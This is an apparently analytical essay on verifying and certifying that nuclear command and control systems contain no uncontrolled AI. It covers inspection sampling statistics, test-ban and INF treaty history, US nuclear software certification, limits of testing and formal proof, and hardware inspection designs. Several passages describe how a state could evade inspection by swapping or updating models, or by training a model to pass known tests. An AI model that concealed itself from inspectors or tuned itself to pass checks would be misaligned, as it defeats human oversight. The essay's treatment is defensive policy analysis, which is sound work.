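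Even if inspectors found the software and could read it, the two sides might disagree about whether it was AI. A decision tree is learned from data, but the finished tree can look like if-then rules written by an engineer. Engineers could also train a neural network, record its answers in several thousand cases, and store them in a plain table. Both would be AI components under a definition based on where the behaviour came from, but an inspector could not tell that from the code and would need the development records.

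### Three claims a state might make

How much these obstacles matter depends on what a state claims. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, checks whether states' declarations are correct and complete. A declaration is correct if the listed items are as the state describes them, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Completeness is much harder to check, and some claims about AI depend on it far more than others.

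The broadest claim would be that a state's strategic forces contain no AI. To verify it, inspectors would need a complete list of computers, software and outside connections, and would have to confirm that no item on it contains AI. The claim would also probably be false. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin points out that staff in nuclear headquarters almost certainly write their papers with software that completes words, which is a trivial use of AI. Drafters could exempt word processors, but they would then have to decide whether to exempt translation, email filters and search.

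A state could instead claim that one named function, such as authorising a launch, contains no AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes a rule of this kind. It would ban AI systems from making nuclear launch decisions even under human oversight, and would either ban AI advice on nuclear strategy or set detailed technical limits on it. Inspectors would need a full plan of the machines and data links that serve the function, but could ignore the rest of the headquarters. Most of the argument would be about where the function's boundary lies, because a launch console with no neural network might still display a recommendation from one.

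The third possible claim is that the state has no AI outside approved limits. This fits the working definition of an uncontrolled AI component and is roughly what the Future of Life Institute's framework would require. Inspectors would compare each installed model with the approved version, look for undeclared models, and watch exercises to see whether officers had the time and information to reject a model's advice. The state could keep useful tools, but it would have to reveal more than if it had none.

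Older experience favours a complete ban within a narrow area. *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* (Krass, 1985), a book from the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, concludes that total bans on an activity are easier to verify than limits on it. If a treaty bans a missile, one photograph of it proves a violation, but if the treaty allows 200, inspectors have to count them. Likewise, if a treaty banned all neural networks from a launch console, finding one should be enough to prove a breach. Extending the ban to all NC3 would not necessarily make verification easier still, because there would be more to search.

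### What a sample can show

Inspectors rarely have time to examine everything, so they choose a sample. Suppose a state declares 100 identical command units, five of which secretly contain a banned model, and inspectors pick ten at random. They miss all five violators only if each of those is among the 90 units they did not pick. The first violator has a 90 in 100 chance of being there, the next 89 in 99, and so on:

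P(no violator selected) = (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58

The inspectors therefore select at least one violator about 42 per cent of the time, but they still have to recognise it. If their test identifies a violator 80 per cent of the time, and its errors on different units are independent, the overall chance of detection falls to about 35 per cent.

| Units inspected, out of 100 | 5 violators, perfect test | 5 violators, 80% test | 1 violator, 80% test |
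|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 35% | 8% |
| 20 | 68% | 59% | 16% |
| 45 | 95% | 90% | 36% |
| 100 | 100% | more than 99.9% | 80% |

The last column is the most worrying for AI. A state that hid one extra missile among hundreds would gain very little, so it would not matter much if inspectors missed it. But one computer that combined all the warning data could influence every later decision, and ten random inspections would find it only 8 per cent of the time. It would make more sense to inspect the few most important machines every time and sample the rest.

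A 35 per cent chance of detection is still useful. If the five violators stayed in place, inspectors who drew a new sample each year would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one within five years. In the repeated game described earlier, where a government that cheats alone gets 5 points a year, a 35 per cent chance of detection each year would deter any government with a δ of 0.74 or more.

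Repeated inspections would also raise the risk of false accusations. If the test wrongly flagged 2 per cent of clean units, ten inspections in a fully compliant state would produce at least one false alarm about 18 per cent of the time. Krass warned that a system built to catch every violation would fill up with ambiguities and suspicions and undermine the confidence it was meant to create.

All these figures assume that the list of 100 units is complete, that inspectors choose freely, and that the state cannot remove the banned model from a unit after inspectors choose it. If the model runs on a machine that is not on the list, inspectors have no chance of finding it, however many listed units they examine.

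### An update after the inspection

Even a perfect inspection of every unit could be out of date by the next day. Suppose inspectors correctly clear all 100 units on a Monday. If the contractor sends out a software update containing a neural network on Tuesday night, all 100 units would be in violation by Wednesday morning.

Breaking out of an agreement takes longer with missiles than with software, because a state has to build the missiles, move them and train crews. An inspection that finds no missiles therefore also provides some evidence about the following months, while a software inspection shows only what was on the machine at that moment. Evidence about the time between visits would have to come from something left behind, such as tamper-evident seals or records.

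With advance notice of an inspection, a state could restore the approved version of a model before the inspectors arrived. Krass treated it as axiomatic that no state will knowingly let foreigners discover a violation on its territory. Hiding a missile in a silo within a few hours is difficult, but a state may be able to replace a model with one command.

A treaty could forbid updates between inspections, but nuclear command systems need security repairs, sometimes urgently, and leaving a known flaw unrepaired for six months would invite an attack. States could instead require notice of each update, but a rival would then learn when a system was vulnerable.

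Training people takes longer than copying files, which gives inspectors some help. Officers need practice before they can rely on a new warning display, and commanders may distrust a model they have never used in an exercise. Inspectors might be able to see such exercises, unless the moratorium allowed realistic testing on a replica.

### Would intrusive inspection be enough?

Lin argued in the *Texas National Security Review* in June 2025 that verification would remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspection. Satellites could detect submarines under construction and missiles in flight, but AI work is mainly civilian and takes place indoors. Lin argued that on-site visits would not solve this problem, because nobody can tell what a computer is doing without viewing the code it is running, and a determined adversary could fairly easily disguise that code's purpose. A state would also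 give up useful military and civilian tools for a promise it could not check. Lin concluded that an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable", and that states should rely on restraint in their own programmes.

The argument is strongest against broad limits. If the United States promised not to use AI to find submarines, inspecting its nuclear command posts would not show whether it had kept the promise, because the software could run on any naval or commercial computer. Lin's main concern in this part of the article is software that would make a first strike easier, and the conclusion seems right for such software.

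Several researchers think narrower claims are easier to verify. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews Baker's argument that verification could become no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already handled, if it focused on things like chips and if researchers developed the methods early. It also describes Hickey's proposal, drawn from the INF Treaty, to design permitted and restricted AI systems so that inspectors can tell them apart. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept that many of the ideal technical tools don't exist yet, but argue that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them.

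Much of this work is about large-scale AI development, where the evidence includes buildings full of expensive processors, so it helps with the largest language models but does little to detect a four-megabyte classifier on an ordinary computer. The point about access is more useful for strategic weapons. A launch system is a bounded set of machines, and the state that built it should know every wire into it. If engineers had kept it physically separate from warning and planning, inspectors with enough access could probably check that it contained no neural network. Lin also prefers AI functions that engineers can separate from the rest of a system, in a discussion of how states can lower their own risks. Nobody has tried such an inspection on a working launch system, and the state might never allow the necessary access.

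A 2026 article in the German-language IPG-Journal replies that political will and trust are larger obstacles than technology. As evidence, it says that the Chinese company Huawei offered European governments its source code for inspection in 2018, but many still rejected its 5G equipment for political reasons. The article also argues that states would have to verify only the models and datasets most likely to create security risks, just as the United States and Russia never opened their whole arsenals to each other.

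The Huawei case supports this only partly. Governments may have refused because they distrusted China, but they also had a technical reason to worry, since a later update could make clean source code unsafe. The suggestion that states submit their riskiest models for testing has a similar gap, because it would work only for models that states were willing to declare, and a state that wanted to cheat would declare harmless ones.

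Still, the history of nuclear verification supports the emphasis on politics. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) judges that the main obstacles to strong verification of nuclear agreements have been political, at home and between states. Krass gives the example of the strategic arms agreements of the 1970s. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported excellent Soviet compliance, but the Reagan administration emphatically rejected that judgment on the basis of the same evidence.

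Political will could lead states to narrow a ban, open their launch systems to inspection and agree on definitions. Even the best detector would go unused without it. But political will also depends on how reliably verification can detect violations. A president who had to tell the Senate that inspectors might miss a banned model nine times out of ten would find it hard to win support for a treaty, however sincere both governments were.

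### How much certainty is enough

When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a nuclear test ban, they argued for years over how to verify the absence of secret tests. Seismographs could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to some of the doubtful sites. In the early 1960s, they typically asked for 20 inspections a year. Burr and Montford (2003) explain in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that this figure came from the idea of sampling 20 per cent of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviets usually offered three inspections, and in late 1961 they withdrew that offer.

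At the end of 1962 the two sides seemed to be moving closer, partly through a misunderstanding. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department guide to its own records, describes two informal conversations, without an interpreter, between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. The Soviets believed Dean had offered to accept two to four inspections, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy agreeing. Dean insisted the figure had been eight to ten. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, and Burr and Montford found that Kennedy would have considered six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work. The Soviets stayed at two or three.

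A quota of 20 implies about 100 unidentified tremors a year. If the Soviets had hidden five tests among them and inspectors had chosen sites at random, three inspections would have had a 14 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site, seven a 31 per cent chance and 20 a 68 per cent chance. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. The chance rises steadily with each inspection, and no number separates a safe treaty from an unsafe one. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes both sides' figures as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

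Fear of spying limited what the Soviets would allow. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, accepted that some tests might go undetected but thought a world without a treaty was riskier. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were deeply sceptical. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections, and the treaty that the two countries signed with Britain in August banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, where they were hardest to verify.

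Woolf (2011) writes in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, that no treaty is "100% verifiable". In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset the danger. The Reagan administration thought this too lax and demanded "effective" verification, which would also catch smaller violations that called for a political response. Woolf finds that the two standards were quite similar in practice. Krass concluded that detecting significant violations in time was the only standard that could sustain a workable system.

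This standard is easier to apply to missiles than to AI. Ten extra missiles might not change the balance between two states that have hundreds, and building enough to matter would take years, so a yearly inspection could give ample warning. With AI, a hidden model's function matters more than the number of copies. Even one copy of a model that could start a launch without human approval would be significant.

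Detecting a violation "in time" is the harder requirement. If a state can install a finished model overnight, a response that takes months to prepare will be late even if the installation is detected immediately. Governments could watch for earlier steps, such as tests and crew training. Krass recommended this approach for small mobile missiles, whose tests are visible even though their deployment is not. But outsiders cannot see a neural network being tested on recorded data, so states would probably have to accept a less demanding standard for AI, or limit the ban to functions where a violation would matter and inspectors could look often.

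### Secret evidence and the INF dispute

Detecting a violation does not settle a dispute if the accuser cannot show how it knows. The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows what can happen when nobody has the authority to decide who is right.

The 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it with a new cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that the accusation included no evidence and no details of the missile. The United States did not publish the missile's Russian name, 9M729, until late 2017. Russia then admitted that the missile existed, but said its longest flight had covered less than 480 kilometres.

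The United States gave a fuller account in November 2018. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each kind of test could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a banned missile. Coats also complained that Russia kept demanding more information to learn how the United States had found out.

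In January 2019 a Russian general said that every surface-to-surface missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014, except intercontinental missiles, had stayed below the treaty's limit. The analyst Pavel Podvig, in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), called this a very strong statement and wrote that the United States should now say explicitly where Russia was wrong. The two governments contradicted each other about how far particular missiles had flown, and the public had no flight data to check their claims.

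Russia put a missile container and a launcher on display that month. The United States and most of its NATO allies stayed away, and American officials objected that nobody could tell how far a missile would fly by looking at a container on the ground. According to SIPRI's yearbook, it was also unclear whether the container or the launcher held a 9M729. Russia had also offered to demonstrate the missile's range if the United States would show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. The Americans refused and insisted that Russia destroy the 9M729.

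Jim Mattis, the US defence secretary, said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". By the older standard of adequate verification, the United States had arguably detected the cheating in time. It left the treaty anyway in August 2019 because it was unwilling to keep to limits it believed Russia was breaking.

A dispute over AI could easily follow the same course. Suppose an American spy reported a neural network in a Russian launch system. Publishing the details might expose the spy, but if Washington withheld them, Moscow could deny the charge and invite journalists to photograph a computer without the network. Russia could also have made each part of the work look legal by training the model as conventional research and testing the launch software without it.

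States could agree in advance on what evidence an accuser must share and who would examine it in confidence. The INF Treaty had a forum for such complaints, the Special Verification Commission. It met in November 2016 and December 2017 without resolving the dispute, and did not meet in 2019, the year the treaty ended.

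## Certifying a system as free of uncontrolled AI

Certification would record one approved version of a system, which inspectors could later compare with the equipment in service. If two governments had agreed on that record beforehand, they could more easily settle a dispute about what the system contains. Nobody yet certifies weapon systems as free of uncontrolled AI, but the United States has long certified nuclear weapon software for safety, and its published rules include many of the same steps.

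### Steps to a certificate

If a state sought a certificate for a missile launch control centre, the certifier would start by drawing the system's boundary, because nothing outside it would be examined. American rules show how much can depend on that boundary. The Department of the Air Force's manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022) exempts aircraft mission planning software from nuclear safety certification, on the grounds that an operator establishes human intent by entering the target data into the weapon system. An AI component could therefore pick the target and still be exempt, as long as a person typed in the data.

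The certifier then lists all the hardware and software inside the boundary. The Air Force counts the logic of programmable chips as software, along with any scripts, configuration files and data files that affect what the weapon system does. A treaty would need a definition at least as broad, because the learned numbers in a neural network are stored in a data file, and a list limited to programs would leave them out.

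Engineers next label each item as automation or an AI component. Code that multiplies long tables of numbers would look like AI, but a lot of ordinary signal processing does this too. The developer would have to show whether the numbers came from a physical formula, measurements or training on data. A cautious certifier would treat any table without a record of its origin as AI.

The next step is to trace every route by which an item could affect a warning or a launch. The Air Force already does part of this. It traces "critical signals", such as the commands to arm, launch or release a weapon, from the person who starts them to the action on the weapon, and lists every component on the way. A component matters if it can interpret the signal or alter it without the receiver detecting the change, so a relay that passes on an encrypted command it cannot read does not.

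This trace begins with a human decision, so it misses whatever influenced that decision. A missile-track classifier does not handle launch commands, but a false report from it could lead someone to order a launch. Certifying a system as free of uncontrolled AI would therefore require another trace, running backwards from each decision through the displays, summaries and sensor feeds behind it. The parties would have to agree where to stop, because the trace would otherwise eventually extend to general sources of information, such as the newspapers the president reads.

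After testing, the certifier issues a certificate that lists the exact version of every item, its permitted connections and uses, and an expiry date. The certificate can also include a cryptographic fingerprint for each file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Later changes to the system would require repeating at least some of the steps. The Air Force does not certify individual components of nuclear-critical software, because components that are safe alone can be unsafe together. For the same reason, a certificate for a model that a contractor had tested only in a laboratory would be weak evidence that the whole system is safe.

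The evidence a state must provide depends on what it claims about the system. To show that the system contains no AI, it would have to provide the full inventory, readable source code and an explanation of every large table of numbers. The certifier could withhold the certificate over a single unexplained file. The state would also have to let the certifier rebuild the software from source to confirm that the reviewed code produces the installed program. Finally, it would have to show what generates the data on each incoming line, since a model could run at another site.

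Certifying that a system contains AI only within stated limits would require most of the same evidence. The certifier would also want each model's fingerprint, purpose, training records and test results, and a demonstration that its output could reach only the permitted screens. The certifier would need to test the human check too. In an exercise, the certifier could show officers a convincing false warning of attack and record how many rejected it in time and what evidence they used.

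### How the United States certifies nuclear software

Surety is the American military's term for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets four standards, which require the armed forces to prevent accidents from producing a nuclear yield and to prevent deliberate unauthorised use, inadvertent use, and unauthorised physical or digital access. The department's announcement, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, presents the update as a way to bring surety and cybersecurity together. In these standards, "prevent" means to make an event less likely, and the department expressly does not promise absolute assurance. A treaty that required certainty about AI would therefore set a stricter standard than the United States sets for the safety of its own nuclear weapons.

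Each military department certifies its own systems, under Pentagon oversight. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020, last amended March 2026) describes the Air Force's process. The manager of a weapons programme reports any new system or modification that might need certification. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center coordinates a plan for the required work, and the Air Force Safety Center certifies that the design is safe. The command that will use the system trains its crews and inspects the first unit. The Nuclear Weapons Center then issues the final approval and updates a master list of certified items, which nuclear units must check for changes at least once a month.

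The software checks are a form of independent verification and validation, in which people who did not write a program check that it meets its specification and does what its users need. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power require similar checks. The Air Force uses two versions. A technical evaluation tests whether software does what the safety requirements demand. A nuclear safety cross-check analysis also looks for anything the software could do that it should not, including anything introduced by sabotage. The Air Force requires the cross-check for software that starts, affects or validates a critical signal, and the technical evaluation for software with a less direct role, such as carrying target data within an aircraft.

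The cross-check team must be independent of the developer in management, finances and technical work, and cannot belong to the same company. The developer may not hire a former team member onto the same programme for three years, or for one software release cycle if that is longer. The team keeps its test methods secret from the developer and reports suspected sabotage directly to the Safety Center. Hidden tests would be even more useful for AI, because a developer who knew the test cases could train a model to pass them without making it better at the real job.

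A foreign government would immediately notice that this independence is limited. The programme office, which wants its system in service, chooses the cross-check team, subject to the Safety Center's approval. A government team can share a senior commander with the developer, and everyone involved ultimately works for the United States. These arrangements protect the Air Force from a careless or disloyal contractor, but they were never meant to protect Russia from the Air Force.

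Outsiders cannot check the results either. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, a study of Strategic Command's instruction on testing weapons and command links, notes that the performance figures remain classified. It warns that the command's methods may overstate the network's wartime reliability, and calls the assessment of AI reliability opaque.

### Whether the rules cover machine learning

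The Air Force's software manual does not mention AI, but several of its requirements would be hard for a neural network to meet. All source code should be intelligible and easy for the verifiers to audit, even if another program generated it. Software may not modify its own instructions, which rules out a model that rewrites its own code in service.

A contractor could still argue that a finished network complied. The code that runs a trained network can be a few pages of readable C, one of the languages the Air Force recommends, and it need not modify anything if the weights, the numbers set by training, are frozen. The network's behaviour depends on those weights, which an auditor can print out but not understand. Some of the standard tests would also be of little help. To show that a program has no unused code, the Air Force prefers to run tests and check that they execute every statement.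 A simple neural network executes nearly every statement each time it runs, so it could pass after one example, even if its weights encoded a response that only one rare input would trigger.

The auditability rule should defeat the contractor's argument, but addressing machine learning directly would be safer. The Air Force had a chance to do so in 2025, when it brought together more than 80 experts to rewrite the manual. According to Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, the aims included keeping up with emerging technology and giving developers more flexibility. The service expected to publish the new edition that year, but its website apparently still carried the old one in July 2026. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), a policy directive from January, does not mention AI. The Pentagon's 2024 instruction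 requires assessments of threats from "emerging and disruptive" technology but does not name AI.

Commercial equipment also creates a gap. In a change to its design manual for nuclear weapon systems, the Department of the Air Force (2020) treats certain unmodified commercial equipment as already certified. This makes sense for safety, but commercial products can now come with a neural network built in, so a certifier looking for AI could not rely on the equipment being unmodified.

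The published surety rules also concentrate on weapons, the aircraft and missiles that deliver them, and their support equipment. A classified directive covers nuclear command and control. AI has advanced furthest in warning and intelligence, so the public rules are most detailed for the systems least likely to use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* calls for a framework for NC3, covering hazards such as automation bias, hallucinations and exploitable software.

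The Air Force is strictest about updates, which matter a great deal for AI. Contractors may not send nuclear-critical software straight into service through the rapid, automated releases common in the software industry. They may update other software this way if data can flow only out of the nuclear-critical part and if automatic safety tests run on every release. A change of compiler or processor can require a new cross-check. The one-way flow is close to the barrier many people want between AI and launch systems, and it shows that weapon designers can work with such a rule.

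### How much testing would be enough

Testers can read a hand-written rule and try inputs on each side of its thresholds. They mostly have to test a neural network by running it on many examples and counting the errors. Even if they find none, they can draw only a limited conclusion.

Let p be the chance that a component fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers can reject, at 95 per cent confidence, any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The highest failure rate they cannot reject is given by:

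(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial failed, the number needed would rise to about 4.7 million.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate testers cannot reject | Time needed at one trial a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 months |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 8 years |
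| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 820 years |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,200 years |

Engineers can run some of these trials on ordinary days. They could run a missile-track classifier alongside the existing warning system and count each hour as a trial. Nearly three and a half years without a false alarm would show a false-alarm rate below one in 10,000 hours. In practice they would need longer, because neighbouring hours share the same weather and season and so are not independent.

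Running the classifier in peacetime, for however long, would not show how often it missed a real attack. There has never been a nuclear missile attack, and the few serious nuclear crises all involved different forces and sensors from today's. In a crisis, a rival might disperse its missiles, jam radars and launch conventional weapons all at once. The classifier would first operate under these conditions when a mistake would be most dangerous.

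A computer could simulate three million attacks, but the result would apply only to attacks like the simulated ones. Let u be the share of real cases that the simulator leaves out. If the model might fail on all of them, the highest failure rate testers cannot reject is roughly:

u + (1 − u) × 3 ÷ n

If the simulator leaves out one real case in 1,000, testing cannot show that the model's failure rate is below about one in 1,000, however many simulations it passes. Nobody knows what share of real cases the simulator leaves out, and an enemy would search for the ones its designers forgot. The sunlit clouds that caused a Soviet satellite's false missile alarm in 1983 were such a case.

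Retraining also sets the count back to zero. Engineers can rerun recorded cases on the new version, but if they used those cases to improve it, the results will look better than they should. A model retrained every month would never build up a long record in service.

Combining separate sources of evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. If infrared and radar warnings each give false alarms less than once in 1,000 trials, and do so independently, both will be wrong at once less than once in a million. About 3,000 trials of each would be enough to support that claim. But testers would have to establish the independence by physical reasoning, because measuring such a low joint failure rate directly would again take three million trials. A certificate could describe but not remove the risks of using AI in nuclear forces that Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues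 are inherent in machine learning.

### Proof and interpretability

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of a sample of trials. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes its aim as proving a technical claim with certainty, given some assumptions. For a small neural network, a proof can cover every possible input within a range. In 2017, for example, Stanford researchers proved properties of experimental networks for preventing aircraft collisions, each with 300 artificial neurons.

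A similar proof might establish that a 1 per cent error in an object's measured speed would never make a classifier relabel a particular satellite as a missile. It would cover errors that no tester had thought to try. But it would not prove that the classifier recognises missiles in general, because nobody can write a complete mathematical definition of how an attack appears in sensor data. Developers use neural networks for this task largely because they lack such a definition, and faster ways of producing proofs do not supply one.

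Proof is more useful for the equipment around the model than for the model itself. Engineers can prove that an operating system keeps two programs apart, or that data can move in only one direction. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, matched its specification. A certifier could use this kind of proof to support a claim that a classifier's output cannot reach the launch software, whatever the classifier does. Someone would still have to check that the chips worked as designed and that nobody had run a cable around the barrier.

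Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a network, is for now better at justifying the refusal of a certificate than its approval. If every simulated attack in the training data began on the hour, the network might have learned to identify attacks by the time, and a researcher who discovered this would have strong grounds for refusal. Failing to find such a flaw is much weaker evidence that the network has none. Fujimoto and Benz do not yet count interpretability as conclusive evidence.

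Certifying what a model can affect is therefore more realistic than certifying that its answers are right. A certifier who cannot show that a classifier errs less than once in a million cases may still be able to show that its errors cannot launch a missile. This approach works for a launch system with a firebreak, but it is much less reassuring for a warning system, where the model's whole purpose is to influence what people believe.

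### Who should certify

National bodies are the easiest place to start because they already have security clearances and no secrets have to leave the country. But a government that wanted to hide a banned model would also employ the people responsible for finding it. Publishing the criteria and a signed statement for each system would help a little. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI developers make verifiable claims, meaning statements that evidence could disprove. For example, a defector or a leaked document could disprove the statement "Version 4.2 of this launch system contains no neural network" much more easily than a general promise to keep humans in control.

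The United States already applies its nuclear certification to some foreign forces. The Department of the Air Force may not let another country use American nuclear weapons until it confirms that the country's systems and procedures meet the same criteria, and the Nuclear Weapons Center also tests NATO allies' aircraft. The allies accept this because the bombs are American. That reason would not apply to certificates exchanged between the United States and Russia or China.

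Rival states could instead form paired teams, with each country's engineers examining the other's systems alongside local colleagues. Argentina and Brazil have done something similar with civilian nuclear material since the early 1990s, through a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. Rivals would have a strong motive to search carefully, but they might also exaggerate faults, or overlook a violation in return for the same favour. If the two sides disagreed, they could deadlock, as the parties to the INF Treaty did.

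A bigger problem is that an engineer skilled enough to find a hidden neural network would probably also notice security flaws. Reading a command system's code closely might show a rival how to break into it, which is not a risk when inspectors count nuclear material. States would accept paired teams more readily for a small launch system with its own simple software than for a warning network full of old code that its owner is still repairing.

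An international body could divide the certification work among accredited laboratories, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does with chemical analysis. The OPCW designates laboratories in many countries and tests them with samples of known content. A laboratory that does badly can lose its status. When inspectors send out a sample, at least two designated laboratories examine it. An AI certifier could test laboratories by hiding small neural networks in ordinary software and counting how many each one finds. The scores would also give governments a measured detection rate, which they need to plan inspections and do not have.

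Chemical weapons inspectors can divide a sample and ship it to two countries, but no nuclear state would send its launch software to a foreign laboratory. The certifying laboratory's staff would have to work on the owner's premises under negotiated limits. It might also be hard to find staff without conflicts of interest, since many of the people who understand modern AI best work for companies that sell it. Fujimoto and Benz describe partnerships between leading AI companies and defence contractors, whose products the laboratory might have to judge.

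The state under examination should not choose its examiners, whichever body does the work. A treaty organisation could draw them by lot from an agreed list, after each state had removed a limited number of names. It could pay them from a common fund, although Brundage and colleagues were unsure how outside AI audits should be funded and recommended a task force on the subject. The Air Force's three-year restriction on hiring would be a sensible minimum for people moving from the certifier to a contractor. To protect secrets, the examiners could publish only their finding and the version number, and leave the full evidence under joint seal at the site in case of a dispute.

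A state that failed certification would need a way to appeal, such as a repeat analysis by a second team that had not seen the first team's conclusions. American practice already allows for expert disagreement, and the Department of the Air Force (2023) instruction on nuclear safety studies addresses how the service handles its own position when study results differ. Other states should also be able to appeal if they believe a laboratory has approved something it should have rejected. The disputed component would normally stay disconnected during an appeal, but without exceptions this rule could leave a dangerous security flaw open for months. The certifier could approve urgent repairs for 30 days while it finished its review, and keep a copy of the old version for comparison. It would also have to limit how often a state could use this exception, because otherwise a government could avoid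 a full examination indefinitely by declaring an emergency every month.

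## Inspecting hardware and software

A certificate records the approved version of a weapon system. Inspectors would then have to check whether the equipment in service matches that version, and whether it still matches after they leave. They could borrow most of their tools from specialists who detect counterfeit chips and computer intrusions. No state has publicly let foreign inspectors use those tools to search its weapons for AI.

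### The CSET design of 2021

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offered an early design for such inspections. They are meant to determine whether a machine, such as a military drone, contains AI and which functions that AI could control. The paper does not deal with nuclear command.

Mittelsteadt divides a machine into parts so that inspectors do not have to read all of its software. Many experts had assumed they would need to, since any unread part could hide a model, but no state was likely to agree to that. In a drone, the part that releases weapons would be a "verification zone", open to inspectors. The fuel system and the operating system would be "quarantine zones", which inspectors would never see and would have to assume contained AI. Inspectors would examine the open part and trace its instructions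 back to their source. They could confirm that a person controlled the weapon only if every instruction came from a person through open, AI-free parts and none could have come from a quarantine zone.

Designers could separate the zones by not wiring them together. Or they could send all instructions through a checkpoint, a short program that accepts only certain commands from certain sources, so that inspectors could concentrate on its code. Mittelsteadt would also allow mixed checkpoints, which might let a navigation model send target coordinates to the weapon but block an order to fire. AI could then choose the target as long as a person gave the order to fire. The US Air Force's exemption for mission planning software also permits this.

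For states unwilling to show any code, Mittelsteadt suggests giving inspectors access only to the hardware of the relevant part. The inspectors would look for processors designed to run AI and check that no outside system could send the part instructions. Mittelsteadt calls this method blunt and would use it to decide which systems need a closer look.

The design also covers the period after an inspection. Inspectors would keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved code, and a device might periodically recalculate the fingerprint and broadcast it. A sensor on the machine would record its normal pattern of electromagnetic emissions and report any departure. Both devices were theoretical. Mittelsteadt also considered giving inspectors a copy of the code scrambled so that it would still run but nobody could read it, although DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, estimated that an expert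 could undo the best scrambling in about a day.

Mittelsteadt acknowledges that the parts of existing weapons are often too interconnected to divide this way, so states would have to build the zones into new systems over many years. Keeping the operating system secret is a more serious weakness. An operating system normally controls the memory of every program it runs, so a hidden one could override a checkpoint even if inspectors had approved the checkpoint's code. Putting the checkpoint on its own small computer, with wires that inspectors could trace, would avoid this problem.

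In its 2022 review of arms control, CNAS cites the CSET paper but calls intrusive inspection a "weak solution" until states can deal with rapid software updates. Continuous monitoring might help, but if a state improved its software on the eve of a conflict, the resulting alert might convince its rivals that it had broken the agreement. CNAS also suggests putting approved code into read-only memory or the circuits of a chip, so that changing it would mean replacing a part. This would suit a launch system that rarely changes, though a technician would have to replace the part for every security repair.

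*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips that could enforce agreed rules as well as report on compliance. It is mainly about data centres but suggests that such chips might also work in military systems. If the chips only reported, a state could switch off the reporting and break the agreement at any time. Enforcement would give a stronger guarantee, but few generals would accept a component in a nuclear weapon system that might block an order because of a rule agreed with the enemy.

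Nobody has publicly tested the whole CSET design on a weapon, but researchers have tested several of the techniques it relies on.

### Boards, chips and cables

To check a circuit board, inspectors would need its parts list, its drawings and ideally an approved board for comparison. They would open the cabinet, photograph both sides of the board, X-ray its inner layers and note every difference. This would reveal the owner's suppliers and layout, which a rival could use to plan sabotage. A chip's markings also prove little, because a different chip can carry the same ones.

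Looking for AI chips has become less useful since 2021. That year, Mittelsteadt cited a forecast that within about five years, 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems would be specialised ones found only in AI applications. Today many ordinary laptop processors include a section for neural networks. Finding such a processor in a command post would not show that the post used AI, and a small classifier could run on a processor without that section.

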